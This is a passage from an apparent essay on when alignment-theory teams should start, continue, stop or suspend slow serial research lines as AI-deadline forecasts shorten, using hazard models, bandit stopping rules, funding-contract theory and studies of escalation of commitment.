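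A nearer deadline makes slow research harder to justify when the work consists of serial steps. With five two-year steps, the research has to be worth 13 times as much as the quick project at first, and this rises to 36 times as the deadline approaches. Length alone doesn't have this effect. A line of research that needs one big insight and averages ten years has to be worth ten times as much as the quick project, however far away the deadline is.

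It follows that a team near the end of a line should react to a new forecast very differently from one near the beginning:

| Two-year steps left | Finishing chance, 15 years | Finishing chance, 3 years | Value needed to go first, 15 years | Value needed to go first, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 60% | 2 × | 2 × |
| 2 | 78% | 36% | 4.3 × | 5.3 × |
| 3 | 69% | 22% | 6.8 × | 11 × |
| 4 | 61% | 13% | 9.7 × | 20 × |
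| 5 | 53% | 8% | 13 × | 36 × |

The two teams described earlier have each spent eight years on a five-step line of research, and one has finished four steps while the other has finished none. Both now read that the mean wait until the deadline has dropped from 15 years to 3. To justify continuing its line before turning to the quick project, the team with no steps done now needs the line to be worth almost three times as much as before. The requirement for the team with four steps done hasn't changed. Its chance of success has fallen from 88% to 60%, which its members may find discouraging, but the quick project has also become less likely to succeed.

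The cancellation is exact only under the assumptions above. If the two-year step has an application lag of two years and the quick project has none, the required value rises from 2.3 times to 3.9 times, assuming the team can start its next project while developers apply the result. If both projects have the same lag, the lag cancels too. If the projects take exactly two years and exactly one year, the required value rises only from 2.07 to 2.40. For a team that will do only one project, it rises from 1.06 to 1.25. The lag is therefore the main thing to check. A theorem that is one step from proof but several years from any use in training still counts as far from finished.

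### What a single median hides

Every calculation so far has used one hazard, which assumes the team trusts a single forecast. When forecasters disagree widely, replacing their forecasts with the median can badly understate the prospects of slow research.

Suppose a team assigns a 70% chance to a mean wait of 1 year until the deadline and a 30% chance to a mean wait of 20 years. The median of the combined forecast is about 1.2 years. The five-step line of research has a (1/3)^5, or 0.4%, chance of finishing in time if the mean wait is 1 year, and a 62% chance if it is 20 years. The weighted average is 19%. A constant hazard with the same median would give 2%.

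| Forecast | Quick project | Five-step line |
|---|---|---|
| 70% short world, 30% long world | 64% | 19% |
| Constant hazard, same median (1.2 years) | 63% | 2% |
| Constant hazard, same mean (6.7 years) | 87% | 27% |

Using the median deadline gives nearly the right chance of finishing for the quick project, because that chance mostly depends on the next year or two. But it understates the slow line's 19% chance by a factor of nine, because almost all of that 19% comes from the long world, and the median barely depends on how long that world lasts. Using the mean overstates it. The safe method is to compute the chance of finishing under each forecast separately, then average the results.

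The slow line's 19% chance is a weaker reason to start it at once than it seems. If the team does the quick project first, the slow line's chance falls only from 19% to 18%, since in the long world there is usually time for both. If it does the slow line first, the quick project's chance falls from 64% to 18%. The slow line would therefore have to be worth 44 times as much as the quick project to go first. That is less than the 82 times implied by a constant hazard with the same median, but more than the 36 times from the earlier example. A long tail is a good reason to finish the slow line someday, but usually not to do it before something that takes a year. This assumes that the team can later resume the slow line where it left off.

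### Serial steps and extra people

The idea that serial work has to start early predates current forecasts. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered when people should work on reducing the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes. The median estimates he cited put roughly human-level AI at 2040 to 2050. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because early researchers might pick the wrong risk or approach, other people might do the work anyway, and later tools might make it easier. He called this problem nearsightedness and recommended spending the early years mostly on choosing a direction, building skills and recruiting people.

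Ord made an exception for serial depth. Deep research may need a long run of stages that must be done in order, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, so some of it should begin early. Ord was less sure of this factor than of any other in the essay. The examples he knew from the business literature involved lead times of a couple of years at most.

Alignment theory has been slower than that. Even allowing for how few people have worked on it, the histories of the Löbian obstacle and the shutdown problem suggest that Ord was too doubtful about serial depth in this field.

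Serial depth is a reason to start early, but it can become a reason to stop as the deadline gets closer. With a mean wait of 30 years until the deadline, roughly what Ord's figures implied, the five-step line would have had a 72% chance of finishing in time. With a mean wait of 3 years and all five steps still to do, the chance is 8%. Someone who supported such a line in 2014 because it needed an early start can put it second in 2026 without being inconsistent. The argument from nearsightedness has also weakened since 2014, because researchers can now study the kind of system they are worried about, though that mostly helps quick projects on current models.

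In January 2026, one reader revisiting Ord's essay argued that the community should have invested more in its own growth over the previous decade, and less in research. That may be right for work that can be divided among many people. But when research steps must be done in order, people who join in 2026 can't make up for the time lost by not starting in 2016.

Nate Soares, who helped write the 2015 criteria for a correctable AI, gives a toy example in which aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 are four chains of 25 years each, which adding staff can't shorten. If advanced AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it gets all 900 years of parallel work done, because only 24 years remain for the 25-year chains. Soares considers observing existing models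 closer to the parallel kind of work, and finding the right concepts for thinking about minds closer to the serial kind. He thinks it may take a new generation of researchers, trained in a flawed framework, to see past its flaws.

Soares uses the example to argue against speeding up AI in exchange for more alignment research, but it also weakens the case for slow research itself. If a chain of serial steps takes 25 years and the mean wait until the deadline is 3, the chance of finishing is about 1 in 4,000. Anyone who accepts both numbers should put their effort into delaying the deadline or into something other than the chain. Soares's numbers are only illustrative, but the more rigid someone thinks the serial steps are, the less they should expect from working on them close to the deadline.

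How much extra groups can shorten a step depends on why it takes so long. If researchers spend most of the time trying approaches that fail, several groups can try different ones at once, and the step ends when any of them succeeds. Two independent groups double λ, and four quadruple it. With a mean wait of 3 years, the five-step line's chance would rise from 8% to 24% with two groups on every step, and to 46% with four. If one person spends the time rebuilding their understanding of a subject, a second group adds much less. Most theoretical steps probably involve some of each.

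Groups also tend to have the same ideas, so each added group contributes less as a field grows. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises forecasts of automated research for assuming that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. So few people work on tiling that a second or third group would probably help a good deal.

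### How long theory takes

The two years per step in the running example are an assumption. The closest thing to a large record of how long theoretical problems take is the history of mathematical conjectures, statements that mathematicians believe but have not yet proved. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that stood for widely varying times, including the Adams conjecture at 8 years, the Weil conjectures at 24, and the Heawood conjecture at 78.

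*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) covers 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 settled and 84 still open. Including the open ones matters because an average over solved problems alone leaves out the hardest. Hisano and Sornette could not reject the simplest model, in which each conjecture has a constant chance of about 1% a year of being settled, for an average wait of 100 years. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for the research group AI Impacts, fits a similar curve to a list last updated in 2020. In that curve, half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years, which corresponds to an average wait of about 169 years.

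Both curves suggest that a conjecture open for 80 years is about as likely to be resolved next year as one open for 10 years. This is only weak support for using a constant λ, because Hisano and Sornette found that three other types of curve fitted about equally well, and the number of mathematicians grew greatly over the period.

A step as hard as a typical conjecture on these lists (λ = 0.01) would have a 13% chance of being finished before the deadline if the mean wait for the deadline is 15 years, and a 3% chance if it is 3 years. But the lists contain famous problems, which often became famous because they were so hard to solve. Hisano and Sornette suspect that the lists are missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to settle. Ordinary theorems, including the ones in alignment papers, are usually much easier.

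The conjecture data also err in the other direction, because they count time only from when someone had stated each conjecture precisely. Researchers in agent foundations spend much of their time working out what to state, and the data don't measure that time. Demski and colleagues' first theorem took twelve years to arrive, though its proof is short.

AI has since made the old rates a poor guide even to proofs. At 1% a year, mathematicians would have solved fewer than one of the 84 open conjectures on Hisano and Sornette's list each year. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on 20 November. On the same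 day, Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs a day later.

The Riemann hypothesis had stood for 167 years, which is not unusual on the old curves. Bergal's gives a conjecture a 37% chance of lasting that long. But those curves don't fit results of this size coming within three months of each other, along with many smaller ones. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers reports that an OpenAI model twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem on which he had spent considerable time. When a step requires proving a precise statement, a team should now use a much higher λ than any table of past conjectures suggests, but it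 has less reason to raise λ when the step is to find the right statement.

Even a proof found quickly may not speed up the next step. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of computer code. His attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Engineers might rely on a theorem about trust even if nobody can follow its proof. But researchers on a serial line of research often need the ideas in one proof to work out what to prove next, and a proof like Alpöge's would not give them any.

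## How long should a line run without results?

The finishing chance is based on the assumption that a line of research is sound, but a team that has worked for three years without results can't take that for granted. The problem may be hard but solvable, or it may have no answer of the kind the team is looking for. Each further year without a result makes the second possibility more likely. At some point the team should stop, even though nobody has shown that the line is a dead end.

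### What silence does to a team's credence

Economists study this choice with a model called the exponential bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004) describe a player who divides time between a safe option with a known income and a risky option that is either good or bad. The risky option pays out at random moments, at a constant rate λ, if it is good and never pays out if it is bad, so a single payout proves that it is good. Their examples are oil companies drilling at a new site and health authorities trying a new drug.

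A research team's safe option is a series of quick projects worth s a year. Its risky option is the slow line, which is sound with probability p. The line succeeds at rate λ if it is sound and never succeeds otherwise.

Suppose the team starts with a credence of p₀ and then works for t years without success. A sound line stays silent that long with probability e^(−λt), and an unsound line certainly does. By Bayes' rule, the team's credence is now

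p = p₀e^(−λt) / (p₀e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀)

A research line that needs one breakthrough might have a 40% chance of being sound and, if sound, a success rate of 0.2 a year, so that success takes five years on average. Out of 100 such lines, 40 are sound. After five years, about 25 of those 40 have succeeded. The other 15 have no results, and neither do the 60 unsound ones, so about 20% of the lines without results are sound.

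The credence falls gradually, to 35% after one year, 31% after two, 27% after three and 8% after ten. It falls more gradually for slower lines. If a sound line takes ten years on average to produce results, five years without any lower the credence only from 40% to 29%. This is awkward for theoretical research, because the slower its supporters expect it to be, the less a lack of results counts against it.

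Years without results are evidence against a line of research only if people were working on it. In the model of Keller and colleagues, the drop in credence depends on the total effort that everyone has put in, so two independent groups working on the same line learn in one year what a single group learns in two. The long wait for a theory of tiling therefore counts only weakly against it, because few people have worked on the problem.

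### The credence at which to stop

The stopping threshold (p*) comes from asking whether one more month is worthwhile. In a short period dt, the line succeeds with probability pλ·dt. A success is worth V, but only if developers have it in use before the deadline, which multiplies its value by e^(−δL). Working on the line costs the team s·dt in quick work. The two sides are equal when pλVe^(−δL) = s, which gives

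p* = s / (λVe^(−δL))

The team needs to look only one month ahead when deciding whether to continue. If the line succeeds in that month, the project is over and the team moves on to quick work. If it doesn't, the line looks worse than before. Neither outcome makes later months on the line more attractive, so a team below the threshold has no future gain to offset the loss from continuing.

In the example, suppose that developers need one year to apply the result, and that a success in use is worth about 21 years of quick work. If the mean wait until the deadline is 15 years, the threshold is 25%. Solving the formula for the credence gives the longest dry spell the team should accept:

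t = (1/λ) × ln[ p₀(1 − p*) / ((1 − p₀)p*) ]

With p₀ = 0.4 and p* = 0.25, the fraction in brackets is 2, so the team should stop after 5 × ln 2, or about 3.5 years, without results. If the mean wait is 3 years, the threshold rises to about 33% (0.326 before rounding) and the team should stop after 1.6 years without results.

| Mean wait for the deadline | Stopping threshold | Longest dry spell | Sound lines still silent at that point |
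|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 25% | 3.5 years | 50% |
| 5 years | 29% | 2.6 years | 60% |
| 3 years | 33% | 1.6 years | 73% |
| 2 years | 39% | 4 months | 94% |

Once the mean wait drops below about 1.9 years, the threshold passes 40% and the team shouldn't start at all.

The last column shows that even with 15 years, a team following the best possible rule abandons half of all sound lines before they would have produced results. Keller and colleagues point out that the optimal strategy includes such mistakes, and that they become rarer when the safe option is worth less or the player is more patient. A later breakthrough by somebody else therefore doesn't show that the team was wrong to stop.

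A new forecast can also give a team reason to end a line immediately. Suppose the team has worked for two years under the 15-year forecast. Its credence is 31%, above the threshold of 25%, so it plans another year and a half. Then it comes to believe that the mean wait is 3 years, which raises the threshold to 33%. The team should now stop, because its credence is still 31%, even though nothing in the mathematics has changed.

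### When a nearer deadline changes the threshold

In this example, the deadline matters only because of the lag. Without the lag, δ drops out of the formula, so the threshold is 23% and the dry spell 3.9 years whether the deadline is 3 or 30 years away. The deadline then affects both kinds of work equally, as it does when choosing the order of two one-step projects. It would also cancel out if quick projects had the same lag.

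The deadline matters more if a result adds value year by year. A theorem that developers need once, when they build the first superhuman AI researcher, has a fixed value as long as it arrives in time. A theory that makes other safety research more productive is worth more the longer people can use it. If it adds v a year until the deadline, its average total value is v/δ, and with no lag the threshold becomes sδ/(λv). This threshold is proportional to the hazard, so cutting the mean wait for the deadline from 15 years to 3 multiplies it by five. With v equal to twice s and the same success rate of 0.2, the threshold rises from 17% to 83%. But quick projects can also produce value year by year, and if they do so to the same extent, this effect cancels as well.

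Keller and colleagues study a case in between, where a good option keeps paying only while the player keeps working on it. A fruitful framework that needs the team's continued attention would be like this. If a sound line brings in g a year on average, the threshold for a single team is

p* = δs / ((δ + λ)(g − s) + δs)

If a productive line of research yields twice as much per year as the team's safer alternative, the team should abandon the line once the probability that it is productive falls below a threshold. That threshold rises from 20% when the deadline is expected in 15 years to 38% when it is expected in 3. Above the threshold, the team accepts less progress in the short term because a first success would lead to years of faster progress, and a nearer deadline leaves fewer of those years.

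Several serial steps have a similar effect, and this is probably the most important case for agent foundations. In the earlier example of a line with five two-year steps, if finishing the first step would prove the whole line sound, the value of that step lies in the chance to finish the other four. If the complete result is worth 50 years of quick work and has no lag, the team needs a credence of only 8% that the line is sound to keep working on step one when the mean wait for the deadline is 15 years. At 3 years it needs 52%. A team that began at 60% could go without a result for 5.6 years in the first case, but only for about eight months in the second. Since the first step takes two years on average even if the line is sound, the team in the second case should probably turn to quick work straight away.

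### Paying for one stage at a time

The bandit model assumes that a line of research produces no results until it succeeds, and that success removes all doubt. But theoretical work usually produces something along the way, such as a special case, a cleaner definition, or a proof that one approach can't work. In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) modeled projects that funders can review repeatedly as new information arrives. A funder who can stop later should judge the next stage differently from the project as a whole.

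Suppose a line of research takes exactly eight years, has a 30% chance of being sound, and would be worth 20 years of quick work if it is. The mean wait for the deadline is 15 years. A team that commits to all eight years gives up 6.2 years of quick work on average, because the deadline may come before the eight years are up, and gains the equivalent of only 3.5. But if the first year's work would reveal whether the line is sound, the team can work for that year and quit if it isn't. That plan is worth about one year of quick work more than never starting.

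This argument for a trial year fails at a mean wait of 3 years. Even if the first year goes perfectly, the remaining seven would displace 2.7 years of quick work and return the equivalent of 1.9, so the team would stop regardless of what it learned. **A stage is a waste of time if even its best outcome wouldn't persuade anyone to fund the next one, unless it is useful by itself.** When the deadline is near, "Let's give it one more year and see" is often a way to avoid the decision, though it sounds cautious.

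*Informative Milestones in Experimentation* gives the prototype as a typical milestone in venture capital, because investors learn something from it about a project's quality before they fund the whole project. The equivalent in theory might be the smallest case in which the idea must work if it works at all. For tiling, that could be a toy agent with limited computing power that has to decide whether to trust one successor.

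A milestone is informative only to the extent that an unsound line of research would miss it. Good mathematicians can nearly always prove something. Suppose a sound line yields a publishable theorem in its first year 90% of the time and an unsound one 60% of the time. A team that starts out 40% confident that its line is sound should go up to only 50% if it gets the theorem, but down to 14% if it doesn't. Teams tend to celebrate such theorems and explain away their absence, even though the absence is stronger evidence here. A harder milestone, which few unsound lines would reach, would make success stronger evidence and failure weaker evidence.

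### Progress that only the researcher can see

Funders of theory also struggle to get independent judgments of progress. Anyone competent can check a proof, but only someone close to the work can tell whether it brings the goal nearer, and that person usually depends on the grant. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, work out the best contract for a multistage project when only the researcher sees the intermediate progress.

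The funder guarantees money until a set date, called the soft deadline. If the researcher reports progress by then, the funder sets a fairly short, hard deadline for finishing. Otherwise, the researcher goes on probation, during which the funder may end the project at random.

The short hard deadline makes honest reports worthwhile. Take a project with two steps that average two years each, and a hard deadline two years after the researcher reports finishing the first. A researcher who has finished the first step has a 63% chance of finishing the second in time, while one who lied still has both steps to do and has a 26% chance. So a false claim of progress gives the researcher more time at first but makes it likely that the project ends without a reward. Probation has a random element because a fixed last day, announced in advance, would give a researcher with nothing to show a strong reason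 to claim progress the day before.

Reports of setbacks can also be false. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) studies projects that run into an unknown number of setbacks. A contractor who has done too little can blame a setback that never happened, or hide a real one until it is useful as an excuse. The best contract again has a soft deadline, with a bonus for early completion. When a setback comes late, the sponsor randomises between cancelling the project and granting the shortest extension that could work, even though cancelling is wasteful at that point. Because the sponsor may grant several extensions in a row, some projects run far over schedule under the best contract.

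These models only partly fit alignment theory. The researchers in them would rather not work, whereas most people in agent foundations took up the field because they worry about AI, and many could earn more elsewhere. Their reports are more likely to be too hopeful than dishonest. But a short deadline after a claim of progress also helps when researchers are too hopeful. If a team says it has overcome the central difficulty, a funder can ask what results should follow within a year and then check whether they do.

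### Lakatos's test, and the time limit it lacks

Philosophers of science argued about the same decision half a century ago. Imre Lakatos held that scientists work within research programmes rather than testing theories one by one. Each programme has a "hard core" of ideas that its followers refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of further assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. Every programme always faces contrary evidence, so contrary evidence alone is no reason to abandon one.

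Lakatos judges a research programme by the kind of changes people make to its theory. The programme is progressive if the changes predict new facts and at least some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only reconcile the theory with facts that other people have already found.

Agent foundations makes few predictions about experiments, so the test has to be adapted. One can ask whether an assumption that researchers introduced to get past one obstacle also solves a problem they weren't thinking of, or whether each theorem needs a new assumption of its own. Demski and colleagues' theorem on agents that choose one action at a time rests on a special assumption, though one assumption in one paper is too little to judge the programme by. The programme is progressing, in roughly Lakatos's sense, if later work replaces that assumption with a natural one that also helps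 with, say, trust between different agents, and it is degenerating if every paper adds to the list of special assumptions.

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, objected that the test sets no time limit. A degenerating programme can recover, and if it is reasonable to wait for that, why not wait a little longer? If no wait is ever too long, scientists can't use the test to decide what to do.

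Lakatos's favourite examples support the objection. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that all atomic weights are whole multiples of the weight of hydrogen. Chlorine, at about 35.5, didn't fit, and for most of a century better measurements strengthened the case against him. Prout turned out to be roughly right when physicists discovered that elements come in isotopes, atoms of different weights, and that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes whose weights are close to whole numbers.

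Lakatos accepted that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme if honest about its record. He added that journals may reject its papers and foundations may refuse to fund it. Feyerabend took this as an admission that Lakatos's method forbids nothing.

Feyerabend was right that a stalled programme might always recover. Unlike Lakatos, a team with a deadline can leave that possibility open and ask whether recovery is likely enough to come in time to justify continuing instead of doing other work. Prout's hypothesis was vindicated after a hundred years, but a theory of trust between AI systems would be useless if it took that long. The stopping threshold turns the team's judgement into a date. Lakatos's distinction still helps the team decide how to count partial results, since a theorem that depends on one more special assumption shouldn't extend the time allowed without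 results by much.

### How people actually stop

Laboratory subjects tend to give up too early. Hudja and Woods (2024) summarise several tests of the exponential bandit, including their own, in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments*. Participants know how likely the risky option is to be good and how often a good one pays, and they decide how long to keep trying it without a reward. A 1997 experiment by Banks, Olson and Porter found that people didn't respond to the discount rate or to the value of information, but its design made it hard to tell when a participant had given up. Hudja and Woods let people switch at almost any moment, so they could measure the stopping point much more exactly. Their participants did respond to the incentives, but were less willing to explore than the theory recommends. Hudja and Woods suspect that people misjudge the value of exploring.

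The bias goes the other way when there are several unknown options. In another experiment by Hudja and Woods, participants chose repeatedly between two options with unknown reward rates, and the task had a 4% chance of ending after every choice, much like a constant deadline hazard. In tasks of this kind, people explore too much, picking the option that looks worse more often than they should. In the model that fitted more participants than any other, people learn from rewards but lean towards whatever they chose last. Researchers could plausibly have the same habit, even without any special attachment to their work.

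A team has another reason to stop early when other teams are working on the same problem. Keller and colleagues show that when separate teams can all use a breakthrough, each would like the others to do the searching. In the symmetric equilibrium of their model, the teams together put in no more effort before giving up than one team would alone, although more effort would be better for all of them. Hoelzemann and Klein found strong free-riding of this kind in laboratory experiments.

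The best-known evidence that people stop too late comes from Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976). Participants played a financial officer dividing $20 million between two product divisions, one of which had been given an extra $10 million five years earlier. Some participants had chosen that division themselves, while others read that someone else had chosen it. All of them saw how both divisions had done since. When the chosen division had done badly, participants gave it far more of the new money if the original choice had been their own. Staw called this escalation of commitment.

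The evidence for this effect is weaker than its fame suggests. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the study with 365 people, about 50% more than the original, and found no escalation. People gave more to the division that was doing better. Unlike Staw, they did not ask the people responsible for the first choice to justify it in writing, which may matter. A preregistered replication in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, found in an economics experiment that people react differently to bad news when they made the first investment and lost money on it. Personal responsibility probably matters in some conditions, but these studies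 don't show that every team will escalate.

Drug companies offer a closer comparison to a research group with a single idea. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature firms, which had many drugs in development, with early-stage firms, which had one or two and had never brought one to market. Phase I is a small trial, mainly of safety. A firm then decides whether to pay for a larger Phase II trial, which also tests whether the drug works, and later whether to pay for a very large Phase III trial.

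| | Mature firms | Early-stage firms | Early-stage firms with large cash reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Patients in Phase II whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Went from Phase II to Phase III | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

The firms with the fewest alternatives continued drug development most often, and their drugs did worst. Of 31 Phase II drugs from early-stage firms with plenty of cash, one went on to Phase III.

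Guedj and Scharfstein explain this with a benefit b that managers get from keeping a project alive. It might come from having skills that are useful only for this drug, or from over-optimism. A firm should continue if the expected payoff minus the cost of the trial is at least the value of giving up, but a manager with a private benefit adds b to the payoff before making the same comparison. In a mature firm, the people who choose among many drugs don't much care which one is chosen.

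The firms with more money took more drugs forward and did even worse with them, which fits Guedj and Scharfstein's reading better than the idea that small firms just had worse drugs. Firms with a lot of cash may differ in other ways too, though. Worse drugs would explain the poor results in Phase II, and the firms might not have known, since Phase I gives little evidence of whether a drug works.

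Even a small private benefit can prolong a line considerably. In the earlier example with a 15-year mean wait, suppose each year on the line gives the team a personal benefit worth a fifth of a year's quick work. The team's threshold then falls from 25% to 20%, and it continues for 4.9 years without a result instead of 3.5. For a logician who has spent ten years on one theory and would be a beginner in machine learning, b may well be larger. The comparison should include the part of b that reflects a real loss from switching, but the rest matters only to the logician, not to people who might benefit from safer AI.

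The laboratory and drug-trial results are compatible because people in a bandit experiment lose nothing by giving up, while the founder of a one-drug company may lose the company. This suggests that researchers who built a line will tend to stay too long, and that newcomers and funders may leave too soon. Experience may matter too. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting with a failing project affects a manager's next decision differently from dropping a promising one. Telling everyone to quit sooner would therefore be bad advice.

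### What written stopping criteria can fix

Before the work begins, a team can write down what would make it stop. The criterion should name a result and the date by which it is due, for example "a theorem by the end of 2027 about trust between agents that can't run every computation to the end". Writing this down early makes it harder to redefine success later to match whatever results turn up. The team should also record how likely it thinks an unsound line of research would be to produce the same result. If that is quite likely, the team needs a harder milestone.

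Someone other than the line's founder should apply the criterion. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this idea in a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*, since most earlier evidence came from students. They found conditional support for giving the later decision to a different person. Funders can get a similar effect by paying in instalments. The cash-poor early-stage drug firms had to persuade outside investors before each trial, and took drugs forward only slightly more often than mature firms did.

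How long a team should work without results depends heavily on its starting credence, and no written rule can supply a good one. If the mean wait for the deadline is 15 years, a team that starts at 30% should stop after 1.3 years, one that starts at 40% after 3.5, and one that starts at 60% after 7.5. If the mean wait is 3 years, the 30% team shouldn't start, while the 60% team should continue for 5.6 years, which is longer than the mean wait. Two colleagues who agree about timelines and follow the same stopping rule can therefore stop years apart. They would do better to ask outsiders for a credence before the work starts than to argue about the stopping date afterwards.

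A fixed date also becomes outdated when forecasts change. A team can replace it with a small table showing how long the research may go without results under each plausible forecast, and agree on whose forecast counts. Otherwise the team can justify continuing by switching to a forecaster who expects a later deadline, or quitting after one alarming report.

Better tools also change how long a team should wait. Suppose AI help with proofs triples the success rate of the example line, from 0.2 to 0.6, while quick work stays as productive as before. At a 3-year mean wait, the team should then wait 2.8 years for results instead of 1.6, because each month has a better chance of success. When it stops, it abandons only 18% of sound lines instead of 73%. But if AI also makes quick work three times as productive, the threshold returns to 33% and the team should stop after about six months, because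 a sound line would have shown something sooner. A team that wrote its criterion before it had such tools should recalculate both rates and say that this is why the date has moved.

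## When is it better to suspend a line than to end it?

In the bandit model, a team that stops never has a reason to restart, because its credence in the line doesn't change after work stops. But forecasts of the deadline do change. The team in the earlier example stopped because the mean wait had fallen to 3 years. It should resume work if it comes to believe that the wait is 15 years after all, though its members may have other jobs by then.

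A team that suspends its line can wait until next year, when it may know more, to decide whether to resume or close it. The benefit of keeping that decision open is called option value. The case for suspending depends on how hard the team would be to rebuild, since a team that could reassemble within a week at no cost would lose nothing by closing the line now.

### What a dispersed team takes with it

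A team's papers hold only part of what it knows. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they haven't put into words and perhaps can't. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew on the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that building nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They concluded that if the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented, and a later programme would have to reinvent part of the craft.

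Knowledge can be lost even in mathematics, where proofs are written down. Scientific American's *Researchers Race to Rescue the Enormous Theorem before Its Giant Proof Vanishes* describes the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry in algebra. The proof is so long and scattered that only a few people know how its pieces fit together. Most other mathematicians use the theorem without knowing how the proof works. In 2011 four specialists wrote an outline as part of a plan to pass the proof on to a younger generation.

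Agent foundations has no finished proof to preserve, so it is more vulnerable to losing people than a field that has one. Much of what its researchers know is which definitions they tried, why those failed, and which of two similar conjectures deserves a year's work. Papers rarely include this. When Demski knew of nobody else still working on tiling, the line could have ended if one person had changed jobs.

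Stopping work on a line does less damage than dispersing the people who do it. A logician who spends a year on a quick project in the same building can come back with most of their knowledge of the line intact. An organisation can make a return more likely by promising to hold people's old posts open for a year or two, which costs much less than paying them to continue the research.

Rebuilding a team takes time as well as money. If a new team needs three years to reach the point where the old one stopped, those years have the same effect as an application lag. They multiply the chance of finishing before the deadline by 0.82 when the mean wait for the deadline is 15 years, and by 0.37 when it is 3 years.

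### Why a team may keep a line it would not start

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied irreversible decisions, using the example of a canal through the Everglades. A government that waits can still build the canal next year, but one that builds it can't restore the wetland. The government should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a good margin. When the benefits drift at random, it may do best to wait until they are twice the costs.

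The same mathematics covers scrapping a project. Closing is then the irreversible step, and a team should take it only when the line is worth clearly less than what its people would do instead. McDonald and Siegel treat a constant chance per year of losing the whole opportunity as an addition to the interest rate, so we can put the deadline hazard straight into their formula. Suppose the value of the line, relative to quick work, drifts with no trend and a variance of σ² a year, and the interest rate is r. The team should close the line when its relative value falls below (ε − 1)/ε, where ε is the positive solution of

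ε(ε − 1) = 2(r + δ)/σ²

With an interest rate of 2%, the formula gives these closing points:

| Typical yearly swing in relative value | No deadline | Mean wait of 15 years | Mean wait of 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 50% | 71% | 85% |
| 50% | 12% | 32% | 56% |

If the line's value swings little and there is no deadline, the team should persist until the line is worth only half as much as quick work. If the deadline is 3 years away on average, the team should close the line once it is worth 85% as much as quick work, because it has much less time to recover. Larger swings justify waiting longer. These figures assume that nobody could ever rebuild the team, so a team that could be rebuilt should close sooner.

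*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm that pays a cost each time it enters or leaves a market. The firm enters only when the price more than covers its running costs plus interest on the entry cost, and it leaves only when the price falls well below its running costs. At any price in between, it should stay where it is, whether in the market or out of it. Economists call this hysteresis, and Dixit found that even small entry and exit costs produce a lot of it. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) uses the idea to explain why firms often stay in business through long periods of losses.

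A research team can be in the same position. If its members would be hard to bring back together, continuing can be right even when nobody would start the line today. The reason to continue is to avoid having to reassemble the team later, so this isn't the mistake of continuing so as not to waste past effort. The same reason would apply to a team that had come together yesterday without any effort.

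Hysteresis can also favour stopping. Weeds (1999), in *Reverse Hysteresis*, modelled research with unpredictable results and found that a firm may do best to abandon it quickly as its prospects decline, sometimes while the firm still expects a profit. Quitting a profitable project makes sense only if the firm can return to it, because stopping is then a way to wait for better conditions. A team should therefore be more willing to stop when restarting is easy.

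### What waiting can teach, and what only work can

Whether to wait also depends on how the team will learn what it needs to know. *Investments of uncertain cost* (Pindyck, 1993) separates two kinds of uncertainty. Technical uncertainty is about how much effort a project will take, and a firm resolves it only by doing the work. Input cost uncertainty is about things like prices and regulations, which change even if the firm builds nothing.

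Pindyck gives a small example of each. In the first, a firm spends $1 on the first phase of a project that will be worth $2.80 when complete. Half the time the first phase completes the project, and otherwise the project needs another $4. The expected cost is $3, so the project looks like a loss of 20 cents. But the firm can quit if the first phase isn't enough, which makes the expected result 0.5 × 2.80 − 1, a gain of 40 cents. The firm should start now, since it would learn nothing by waiting.

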